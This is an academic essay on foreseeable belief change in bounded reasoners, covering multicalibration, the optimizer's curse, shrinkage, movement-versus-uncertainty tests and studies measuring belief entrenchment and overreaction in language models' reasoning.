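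Some credences held partway through reasoning are like running totals. A juror who feels 90% sure of guilt when the prosecution finishes may be recording only how strong the case looks on the arguments so far, and may fully expect the figure to fall after the defence has spoken. This does no harm if the juror doesn't act on the figure. A juror who had to bet on the verdict before hearing the defence would need a credence that already allowed for the defence's case, and should not expect that credence to fall.

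On this reading, Staffel's distinction permits drift only in figures that don't yet serve as estimates. If it exempted every credence short of a final conclusion, the norm would apply to almost nothing. Someone wondering whether any odd number is perfect may never reach a conclusion, and bounded reasoners usually have to act before they have finished thinking.

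## Who must be unable to predict the change, and what correcting it costs

Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes and shows a reasoner the product, which is 1,000 digits long and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Then either both primes leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 3, and the two cases are about equally common. Nobody knows a fast way to tell which case holds without factoring the number.

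The reasoner should therefore be 50% confident that both primes leave a remainder of 1. It knows that factoring the number would move this credence to 0 or 1, but not which. It thinks the two are equally likely, so on average it expects its credence to stay at 0.5. The person who chose the primes, however, can predict the change exactly.

Much of the dispute over foreseeable belief change is about who must be unable to foresee it. Van Fraassen and Goldstein were concerned with changes the reasoner itself expects. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out patterns that a polynomial-time trader could exploit without limit. In his experiment, Dorst found drift that he could predict, though perhaps his participants could not. A reasoner can meet one of these standards and fail another, so we need a way to choose among them.

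### A cheap correction and an impossible one

Take a reasoner that makes a quick guess at each of many questions and then thinks each one through. Its quick guesses average 0.60, its considered credences average 0.66, and 66% of the claims are true. A tally of past questions would reveal the pattern. The reasoner can then remove the average drift by adding 0.06 to each new guess, at the cost of one addition. (It would need a gentler rule for guesses above 0.94.)

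Suppose the person with the secret primes runs a lottery with ten tickets. Eight tickets win if both primes leave a remainder of 1, and two win if both leave a remainder of 3. The reasoner's credence that a randomly drawn ticket wins is 0.5, and factoring the number would move it to 0.8 or 0.2. An observer who knows the factors can predict the direction every time, but the reasoner can't, because finding the direction takes as much computation as finding the answer.

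The lottery involves a much larger change, but only the quick guesses are flawed. Adding 0.06 to the guesses cuts their average squared error by 0.06², or 0.0036. Factoring the number would cut the expected squared error on the lottery from 0.25 to 0.16, an improvement 25 times as large. The reasoner should still stay at 0.5, because it doesn't have enough compute to factor the number and no smaller computation would help.

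Most cases lie between these two. Suppose half the questions behind the average rise of 0.06 are about primes, where guesses rise by 0.16, and half are about digits, where they fall by 0.04. Adding 0.06 to every guess leaves those about primes 0.10 too low and those about digits 0.10 too high, so anyone who can tell the topics apart can still predict the change. The reasoner could correct each topic separately, but there may be further patterns within each topic, and it has to stop looking for them at some point.

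### Passing every test in a chosen class

Computer scientists faced the same problem when they studied discrimination by programs that score people. A lender might give everyone in a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan, which could be right on average for the group but far too low for its reliable members. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose a stricter standard called multicalibration.

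Their standard starts with a collection C of sets of cases. The sets may overlap, and a program of limited size must be able to recognise the members of each from information available beforehand. The predictions are α-multicalibrated if, within each set, the average true probability among the cases that received the same prediction v is within α of v, leaving aside a small fraction of the set.

For a bounded reasoner, each case is a question, and the information available beforehand is whatever the reasoner has when it makes its quick guess. We can use its considered credence in place of the true probability. Multicalibration then requires average drift of at most α in every sizeable group of questions in C. Adding sets to C makes the standard stricter, because whoever is looking for drift can then check more groups.

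Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example about rain to explain why the sets must be recognisable beforehand. A forecaster gives each of ten days a 0.8 chance of rain in one city and a 0.2 chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the wetter city and two in the drier one. The wetter city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a 0.8 chance of rain, while equally sunny days in the other city were given 0.2. That is true, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance. The same reply applies to someone who has seen the factors and complains that 0.5 was too low for the lottery.

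The algorithm for meeting the standard repeats corrections like adding 0.06. It looks for a group of cases that share a prediction but have a different average outcome, moves the prediction to that average, and repeats. Moving a fraction w of all predictions by a distance d reduces the average squared error by w × d². Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, and the algorithm corrects only groups that contain at least 1% of the cases and whose predictions are off by at least 0.05. The average squared error starts at 0.25, and each correction removes at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. If the algorithm can measure the averages exactly, it must finish within 10,000 corrections.

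The finished predictor need not be much larger than the tests. If a logic circuit with s gates can recognise each set, and each set contains at least a fraction γ of the cases, then a circuit whose size is at most a fixed multiple of s/(α⁴γ) can make the predictions. This bound holds however complicated the truth is, but halving α makes it sixteen times as large.

Finding the predictor is harder. The general algorithm's bound on the number of solved examples grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, while its bound on running time grows in proportion to the number of sets. Going from a thousand sets to a million doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by a thousand. Some collections of sets have a structure that allows a faster search, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in general the task is as hard as a learning problem known to be very difficult, finding a rule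 slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in a given class does clearly better than guessing. Under cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of sets.

These corrections need not reduce accuracy much. For any collection of existing predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the collection. If α is 0.001, the increase is less than 0.006. When the corrections substantially change an existing predictor's answers, they improve its accuracy.

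Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, extend the idea to a much wider range of tests. A testing program A receives a case together with either its real outcome or a simulated one, which comes from tossing a coin weighted to match the prediction. The predictor succeeds if, for every program in the chosen class:

|Pr(A outputs 1 on a real outcome) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

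In one of their examples, half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can guess which much better than chance. A predictor that always answers 1/2 therefore passes every efficient test. Its predictions are as far from the truth as those of the reasoner with the 1,000-digit number, and neither is at fault. Passing the tests therefore does not guarantee that predictions are close to the true probabilities.

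The resources needed for correction depend on how closely the testing programs may examine the predictor. In the bounds below, s is the size of the testing programs, q is the number of queries each may make to the predictor, and d is the number of bits describing a case. In the last row, the testing programs may grow as a fixed power of d plus the length of the predictor's code.

| What the testing program receives | Size of predictor that is enough |
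|---|---|
| The case and outcome, with or without the prediction | O(s/ε²) |
| Also the predictions for other cases of its choice | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Also the predictor's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Passing tests that use only the prediction for the case at hand is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The computation required rises sharply once a testing program can query predictions for other cases, because it can then use the predictor's answers to easy problems to check its answers to hard ones. Dwork and colleagues apply this to counting the groups of k points in a network where every point in the group is linked to every other. A testing program with too little time to count groups of six can query the predictor for several counts of groups of five and combine them. If the known counting methods are close to the best possible, some predictors must do nearly as much computation as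 it takes to find the true answer, even though every testing program is fast.

A reasoner that wants its belief changes to be unpredictable to itself can question itself about any claim, just as a bookie may request a price on anything. With that access, passing quick tests for predictable changes takes a lot of computation. It would be unreasonable to demand that a reasoner pass every such test, because this might require nearly all the thinking it was trying to avoid.

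Both sets of bounds hold at a definite tolerance, whereas the guarantee against polynomial-time traders holds only in the limit. However, the bounds require a fixed distribution of questions, so they help little with a single claim such as the one about odd perfect numbers.

### The optimizer's curse

Some correctable drift comes from the way a reasoner uses its estimates, even if each estimate is sound. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so whoever chooses that option will be disappointed by that much on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment would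 be about 2.

If a reasoner spends a minute on each of three plans and then picks the most promising, further thought will tend to lower its opinion of the chosen plan. The reasoner can predict this without knowing anything about the plans except how rough its estimates are.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the problem is general. The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its disappointment (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's disappointment averages zero, so the chosen option's average is at least zero. It is exactly zero only if the reasoner is certain to choose the best option.

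The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the gaps measured in standard errors.

| Gap between neighbouring values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
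| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a mistake in its simulation. The curse is much more persistent than that figure suggested.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would expect of a typical option. In the version that Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe, the typical value is the average of all the estimates:

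corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average estimate

w = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true values across options and SE is the standard error of the estimate. If V and SE are both 1, then w is 1/2, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1 when the options average 0. If all the options are equally good, V is 0 and every estimate moves to the average, which removes the 0.85.

Shrinkage works because it approximates a Bayesian's expected value for each option given all the estimates. That expected value already allows for the chance that a high estimate was lucky, so learning that the estimate is the highest doesn't change it. The reasoner still needs a reasonable value for V. If all the options are equally good but the reasoner thinks V is 1, and it knows their average is 0, it halves each estimate. The winner still looks worth 0.42, so half the drift remains.

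When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinkage never changes their order, so the reasoner makes the same choice but has a better estimate of its value. When precision varies, shrinkage can change the choice. Suppose V is 1 and typical options are worth 0. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the reasoner switches to the second option.

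Another remedy, which needs no assumption about V, is to make two independent estimates of each option and use one set to choose and the other to value the choice. The average disappointment is then zero, but each estimate gets only half the available effort. If an analysis with full effort has a standard error of 1, an analysis with half the effort has a standard error of about 1.4. With options spaced 1 apart, the chance of choosing the best falls from 73% to about 63%.

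Berman and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they simulated experiments on two treatments. When the treatments differed greatly, the apparent winner's uncorrected average was the least biased estimate of its value. When they were similar, it was better to choose the winner on one half of the data, estimate its value on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. The uncorrected averages were best for deciding which treatment to use whenever there was a real difference. Corrections can add random error, and there is little bias to correct when the better treatment nearly always wins.

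### Estimating one's own average error

Shrinkage corrects for one known source of error. The economist Robin Hanson asked what reasoners should do about their errors in general, in a thesis chapter that became *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A Bayesian wannabe is someone who would reason as a perfect Bayesian if they had the computing power. In *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson models a wannabe's estimate of a quantity as the value a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same information, plus an error. The error is a raw mistake m minus a correction c.

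A wannabe can't afford a separate correction for every situation. Hanson therefore supposes that it must use the same c throughout some set of situations. The part of its expected squared error that depends on its mistakes is:

(variance of m) + (average of m − c)²

The best constant correction c is the average mistake, which makes the average error zero. Adding 0.06 to every guess is a correction of this kind. The variance remains, because removing it would require telling the situations apart. Dividing the questions into primes and digits makes the sets smaller.

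Hanson argues that if a reasoner knows this result and estimates that its average error is not zero, it should expect to gain by changing its correction. A sensible wannabe will therefore consider itself unbiased on average, even though it knows it makes mistakes. But this requirement concerns only the reasoner's opinion of its own bias, so a reasoner could meet it by declaring its average error to be zero, much as a heuristic estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by fiat. Establishing whether the declaration is true requires worked examples.

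Hanson's main result concerns two wannabes who start with the same prior and knowingly disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfect Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Suppose two wannabes, Ann and Bob, do, and Ann's estimate is at least 0.20 above Bob's whenever both recognise that they disagree. In the simplest version, each can identify those situations exactly. The estimates that perfect Bayesians would make from Ann's information and from Bob's must then have the same average over those situations, because both averages equal the average of the quantity itself. The whole gap must come from errors, so Ann's average error is at least 0.20 higher than Bob's.

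If each thinks their own average error is zero, they must also disagree about whose average is wrong. But neither has private evidence about this, because an average over all the relevant situations is the same whichever one they are in. Hanson compares them to two people who value the same gold coin differently because they use different approximations of pi. His theorem allows the agreement, the self-assessments and the recognition of the disagreement all to be approximate.

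The same reasoning applies to one person on two days. If a reasoner's credence is 0.40 today and they expect it to be 0.60 tomorrow, the betting argument cannot establish which credence is at fault. Hanson's result suggests looking at the average errors, which are properties of a method of reasoning and can be estimated from a tally of similar questions. Hanson concedes that the exact averages would be extremely difficult to compute.

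### When to leave drift alone

We can calculate what the correction of 0.06 is worth in money. Suppose people offer the reasoner tickets that pay a dollar if a claim is true, at prices drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 cents. Raising its credence from 0.60 to 0.66 changes its decision only when the price is between 60 and 66 cents. This happens 6% of the time, and the reasoner then gains 3 cents on average, so the correction is worth 0.18 cents per offer. For the lottery, learning the factors would be worth 4.5 cents per offer, but factoring a 1,000-digit number would cost far more.

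Even the small correction requires more than an addition, because the reasoner must first estimate the drift from worked examples. An estimate from too few examples can make its guesses worse overall. Suppose the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their average. Estimating the drift from n questions then adds 0.09/n to the expected squared error of each corrected guess, while correcting a drift of 0.06 removes 0.0036. The reasoner therefore needs more than 25 examples to expect an improvement. For a drift of 0.02, it needs more than 225. If it wants separate corrections for ten topics with drifts of about 0.06, it needs more than 25 examples of each.

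With fewer examples, the reasoner can apply part of the estimated correction, as it would shrink any other noisy estimate. With 25 examples, applying half the correction gives an expected gain of 0.0018. So weak evidence of drift usually has some value, but the gain may be too small to justify collecting it.

Credences also depend on one another. A reasoner that raises its credence in a claim from 0.60 to 0.66 must lower its credence in the denial to 0.34, and then revise every other credence that depends on the claim. This takes little computation for an isolated guess, but if hundreds of other beliefs depend on the claim, revising them might take more computation than thinking the question through.

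A reasoner can therefore have good reason not to correct drift it knows about. If it is about to think the question through before acting, its considered credence will replace the quick guess, so there is no point in correcting the guess. If no available bet is near the disputed range, the correction will not change what it does. And if it knows that guesses of some kind are biased, but would need an hour to find out whether this guess is of that kind, it may reasonably spend the hour on something else.

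These excuses are weaker when the reasoner has already worked out the size of the drift in the credence it is about to use. Most of the work is then done, and for an isolated guess the reasoner only has to add the drift to its credence. If it doesn't, a bookie could buy tickets from it at 60 cents and sell them back at 66. Losing 6 cents on one ticket may be tolerable, but on ten thousand tickets the reasoner would expect to lose $600.

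Removing drift that a reasoner foresees itself therefore usually takes little effort. Requiring it to remove drift that others could foresee is reasonable only if the correction is worth more than the effort of finding the pattern. Tallying a few hundred primes meets that condition for anyone who often bets on primes, but factoring the number in the lottery does not. There is no exact line between such cases, because working out whether a search for bias is worth the effort also takes thought, so at some point the reasoner has to rely on a rough rule about when to look.

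## Tests for predictable drift in people and language models

The simplest test for drift in a reasoner's credences is to record them before and after it thinks about many questions, then average the changes, as Dorst did with his word searches. But the average can be zero even when the individual changes are predictable. Suppose that, after thinking, credences that started above 0.5 rise by 0.05 and those that started below 0.5 fall by 0.05. If there are equally many of each, the changes cancel, but anyone who knows an initial credence can predict which way it will move.

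Two other measures can detect this pattern. One compares how far credences move with how much certainty they gain, and the other is the slope of the change in credence against the starting credence. Neither requires knowing the right answers, so researchers can use both on unsettled questions.

### Movement and certainty

People who keep changing their minds ought, on average, to be getting more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into an equation. They define the movement of a credence as the sum of the squares of its changes. The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. If the credences form a martingale, then between any two times:

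E[movement] = E[uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end]

Someone who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain loses 0.25 of uncertainty, so their movement must average 0.25 however many steps they take. Suppose their credence first goes to 0.75. It then has a 0.75 chance of rising to 1, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. It has a 0.25 chance of falling to 0, for a total of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The average is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.25. A first step down to 0.25 gives the same average, and so does a single jump from 0.5 to certainty.

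The proof takes one line of algebra. For a step from p to q:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed once the reasoner's belief is p, and a martingale's expected change is zero, so the expected product is also zero. Adding up the steps gives the equation.

Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when credences tend to move back toward 0.5, and falls short when they tend to move further from it. In the simple models that Augenblick and Rabin study, people's beliefs move too much if they overreact to news or neglect what they knew before, and too little if they underreact or cling strongly to their first view.

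A single path can be suspicious for moving too much, but not for moving too little. If a Bayesian starts at 0.5 and eventually becomes certain, total movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.07 with a more careful argument. Low movement, however, can be common. Suppose someone is waiting for a disaster with a 50% chance of happening within the year. If it doesn't happen, which should be the case half the time, their credence in a safe outcome may creep from 0.5 to 1 in hundreds of tiny steps, with almost no total movement.

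The test cannot detect drift from a credence of 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero there. A reasoner who always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625. Haley, whose credence starts at 0.5 and drifts to an average of 0.58 after her search, would also pass.

### Forecasters, a baseball program and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose credences moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable trait. During baseball games, a program's estimates of the home team's chance of winning moved slightly less than their uncertainty fell. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange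 Betfair came close to passing the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Careless reporting could also produce excess movement, because random error moves reported credences without making anyone more certain. The error adds twice its variance to the expected excess at each step. In a simulated example, Augenblick and Rabin found that error could explain the forecasters' 20% excess only if it were so large that a person whose real credence was 0.5 would report figures scattered across a range nearly 0.5 wide. They add that if a person's real credences fluctuate this much, the fluctuation is a fault that the test should detect.

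For a quantity such as a future wage, the test compares movement in a person's estimate with the fall in their perceived variance. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) used a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was 518% of the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

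However, opposite errors can cancel out in an average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. A group that received both kinds might therefore pass the movement test while getting nearly every update wrong.

The forecasters and the workers were receiving news as well as thinking, and the results do not separate the effects of the two. They show that people's credences often fail the test over months or years. This is some reason to expect credences to fail it when people think without receiving news, but the studies did not measure that.

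### What a failed test rules out

Even a clear failure on one of these tests does not prove that someone has broken the rules of Bayesian updating. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example in which every person in a large group starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim. Later, a quarter of them are at 0.8 and the rest are at 1, so the average has risen to 0.95.

Molavi shows that all these people could be perfect Bayesians who were wrong about what evidence to expect. Suppose each of them began with these probabilities:

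| | Evidence that leads to 0.8 | Evidence that leads to 1 | Some other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The claim is false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

The first row adds up to 0.5, as it should. Conditioning on the first kind of evidence gives a credence of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8, and conditioning on the second gives 1. Each person also assigned a 0.4375 chance to evidence that would have lowered their credence to 0, so they expected no change on average, but that evidence was never going to arrive. The mathematician facing a troll makes a similar mistake by balancing each theorem against a refutation that the troll could never have shown.

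Molavi proves that the example generalizes. When there are finitely many possibilities, almost any pattern of later credences is consistent with Bayesian updating, provided that nobody comes to believe something they had given a probability of zero. In *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi restates this condition as requiring the starting credences to be a mixture of the average later credences and some other credences. For a single claim, any starting credence strictly between 0 and 1 meets this requirement.

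A martingale test on a group therefore jointly tests whether people update correctly and whether they are right about the process that produces their evidence. Molavi thinks an experimenter can isolate the first question in a laboratory by controlling the process and describing it to the participants. An experimenter could also ask people for their probabilities about both the evidence and the claim.

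When a reasoner thinks, its own calculation produces the evidence. A reasoner that initially gives every number near one million a 0.5 chance of being prime is in the same position as Molavi's Bayesians. Its credences will fall on average, but that doesn't show that it foresaw the fall. Measuring its credences before and after thinking can't establish this unless the experimenter also asks the reasoner what it expects.

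### The slope of the change

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a test of this kind to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Their score is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change in a credence from its earlier value:

change = slope × earlier credence + constant + error

If the slope is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more, or fall by 0.05 less, than one that starts at 0.3. The slope is zero for a martingale. He and colleagues call a positive slope "belief entrenchment" because it means reasoning tends to push credences further in the direction they already lean.

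They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some were about whether a future event would happen. Others came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The rest were about whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step (chain of thought). A judge model, usually GPT-4o, then read the steps and wrote down a probability for the start and for the point after each step.

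He and colleagues ran each model on each kind of question under three sets of instructions, which gave 54 chain-of-thought settings. The slope was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.103 on ChangeMyView and 0.086 on paper review. These slopes are for a single step of reasoning. If each of five steps had the same effect, a slope of 0.037 would become 0.20 over the whole chain, and 0.103 would become 0.63.

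The three sets of instructions provide a check on whether the slope measures entrenchment. One told the model to be critical of its first opinion, one gave no guidance, and one told it to argue only for what it already believed. Averaging the published slopes over the six models gives:

| Instruction | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be critical of your first opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
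| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

On forecasting, the slope doubles when the model is told to entrench itself, as one would expect from a measure of entrenchment. The instructions make little difference on ChangeMyView. On paper review, telling the model to argue one side reduces the average slope to zero, and all three negative slopes come from this combination. (The 18 published slopes for paper review average 0.057. The reported average of 0.086 matches the mean of their absolute values.) So something besides entrenchment must affect the score, at least on paper review.

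He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question. On forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

The score leaves out the constant in the equation, so it can miss the simplest kind of drift, in which every guess shifts by the same amount. The table below compares the three measures on a reasoner whose guesses all rise by 0.06, one whose guesses move a ninth further from 0.5, and Haley. The second reasoner's guesses start with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

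| Pattern | Average change | Slope | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses averaging 0.60 all rise by 0.06 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.012 |
| Guesses move a ninth further from 0.5 | 0 | +0.11 | −0.007 |
| Haley's search, always from 0.5 | +0.08 | None, as the start never varies | 0 |

The reasoner whose error a single addition could correct has a perfect Martingale Score. A reasoner that never changes its beliefs also passes all of these tests, much as a heuristic estimator can satisfy iterated estimation simply by being defined to do so.

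### Entrenched reasoning or timid first guesses

A positive slope shows that someone who knows the earlier credence can predict part of the change. It does not show which of the two credences is wrong. He et al. attribute the slope to the reasoning, but initial credences that were too close to 50% would produce the same slope.

Suppose a model's considered credences are perfectly calibrated, but its first guesses are the same credences pulled a tenth of the way toward 0.5. A claim that will end at 0.80 starts at 0.77, and one that will end at 0.20 starts at 0.23. Then:

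first − 0.5 = 0.9 × (considered − 0.5)

change = considered − first = (1/0.9 − 1) × (first − 0.5)

The slope is 1/0.9 − 1, or 0.11, even though the reasoning is unbiased. Many people hedge toward 0.5 like this when they have to answer before they have thought. If the model knows about the pattern, its first guesses violate the expectation form of reflection, and it could correct them by increasing each one's distance from 0.5 by a ninth. That would mean trusting the first guesses more, rather than trusting the later reasoning less, which is the remedy for entrenchment.

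Reporting the slope separately for each step would help distinguish an underconfident first guess from entrenchment. An underconfident first guess would produce a slope only at the first step, while entrenchment should produce one for as long as the model keeps arguing. The test would not be decisive, because a model that corrected its underconfidence gradually would also show a slope at later steps.

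The answers to the forecasting questions provide better evidence. He and colleagues compared the size of the slope with the average squared error of the final forecasts and found that settings with larger slopes had larger errors. The error was a little under 0.25 when the slope was close to zero, and above 0.25 when the slope was about 0.04. A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would get an error of 0.25.

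The expected squared error of calibrated credences cannot exceed 0.25, because a claim with credence p contributes p(1 − p). So the considered credences in the settings with the larger slopes were probably not calibrated, and underconfident first guesses cannot fully explain those slopes. The models seem to have become more confident despite having little information about the events, which supports He and colleagues' interpretation in the case of forecasting.

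It is weaker evidence that the slope itself increased the error. If first guesses with a standard deviation of 0.18 are calibrated, moving them a ninth further from 0.5 adds only 0.0004 to the average squared error. If they contain no information, the same change adds 0.0076, or 19 times as much. The added error therefore depends mostly on how bad the first guesses were. A third of the settings also include instructions to argue one side, which could increase the slope and the error independently. He and colleagues adjusted for the model, the instructions and the method of reasoning, but they did not vary the slope by itself.

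They report that reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on the whole. This doesn't rule out entrenchment, because they measured closeness by plain distance, which rewards exaggeration. Someone with good grounds for being 60% confident minimises their expected distance from the truth by claiming to be certain.

He and colleagues found no clear link between slope and accuracy on paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as right answers. The largest average slope came from ChangeMyView, where slope can't be compared with accuracy because the questions have no right answers. He and colleagues also did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek R1, the only such model in the main experiment, had a significantly smaller slope than the others.

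Another difficulty is that the judge, GPT-4o, was asked for its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. Its answers therefore measure how persuasive the reasoning was to GPT-4o, which may differ from how confident the reasoning model was. Other judges, including two people, gave broadly similar probabilities, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the two people rated only about 20 questions each, and agreement among judges does not establish how confident the reasoning model was.

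### Noise in the first measurement

If random error makes the first measurement of a credence too high, the measured change will be too low by the same amount, because the next measurement will probably not repeat the error. Measured credences therefore tend to fall after high first measurements and rise after low ones, so even a perfect reasoner would show a negative slope when measured change is plotted against the first measurement.

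The effect can be large enough to hide a real slope. For example, suppose the model with timid first guesses, whose true slope is 0.11, has considered credences with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of the error in the first reading | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.11 |
| 0.05 | +0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.15 |

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derive this bias and a way to remove it. In place of the current credence, they use the one measured a step earlier:

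corrected slope = Cov(change, previous credence) / Cov(current credence, previous credence)

Here Cov stands for covariance. The error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the current and next ones, so it cancels out on average. Akke and colleagues checked the method on a simulated perfect Bayesian after adding noise to its credences. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have wrongly suggested overreaction, and the corrected slope was 0.002. A similar correction reduced the Bayesian's apparent excess movement from 0.024 to about −0.001.

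They then tested five newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing experiments in chemistry and biology. A model might have to find the best combination of ligand, base, solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of experiments and received the results. A judge model read the reasoning from each round and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

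Even after the correction, the slopes were negative and the movement was excessive in every round. This held whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave them generic labels or disguised the problem completely. The first results moved credences roughly three times as much as later ones. These models gave too much weight to new data, whereas the older models in the Martingale Score experiments had moved further toward what they already believed.

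The two findings are compatible, because only one involves new data. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench their existing beliefs when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive it. That may be right, but the models, the questions and the judges' instructions differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. Molavi's warning also applies, since a model that wrongly expected the first few experiments to be highly informative could be updating correctly given its own probabilities.

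Independent noise cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it lowers slopes. If their readings contained such noise, the true slopes were larger. But their judge filled in all the probabilities for a question in a single response, so its errors were probably related. If the judge overrates a claim by the same amount in every reading, the changes between readings are unaffected. The correction also cannot be applied to a first credence, which has no earlier reading. An experimenter would have to measure the first credence twice, in separate runs, and use one reading to correct the other.

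### Answering the same question again and again

An older line of work tests whether a language model's successive predictions are consistent with one another. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck, Wang and Holmes began this work in 2024 with artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. They found violations of the martingale property and concluded that language models are not, in general, Bayesian.

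Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Because each question had only a few options, they could read the exact probability of each option from the model's output and didn't need a judge. They then averaged these probabilities over many runs to check whether later answers, such as the tenth, had the same distribution as the first.

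In Kim and colleagues' main example, a question from a test of common sense, the average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. When the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, most of the early shift disappeared. Kim and colleagues also trained models to keep their predictions steady from the start, which reduced the drift without reducing accuracy. They point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, because credences can still change predictably within individual runs.

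This design avoids Molavi's objection because the model's own probabilities generate each answer, so the evidence comes from the same process the model predicts. The early drift is therefore inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. The other experiments don't establish this kind of inconsistency.

The experiment has little bearing on deliberation, because between answers the model does no further work on the question and learns nothing about it except what it has just said. A person could repeat a guess aloud until it settled, and a calculation might still move it a long way in a predictable direction. The experiment does measure whether repetition alone shifts a model's probabilities. If repetition does shift them, an experimenter who asks for credences before and after reasoning has to allow for the effect of asking twice.

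### Testing the norm on thinking itself

To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would need to use claims whose truth is already known and record five numbers for each. The first two are separate measurements of the reasoner's initial credence, which allow a correction for noise. The third is the reasoner's forecast of its average credence after thinking, and the fourth is the credence it reaches. The fifth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

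If the reasoner's forecast of its later credence differs from its first credence, it foresees its own drift and breaks its own standard. If the two agree but the actual credences still move in a pattern, the reasoner meets its own standard but fails the statistician's.

Comparing the credences with the correct answers shows which are wrong. For example, some claims might start at a credence of 0.77 and end at 0.80 after reasoning. If 80% of them are true, the initial credence was too low. If 77% are true, the initial credence was right and reasoning made it too high. If only half are true, both credences were too high and reasoning increased the error.

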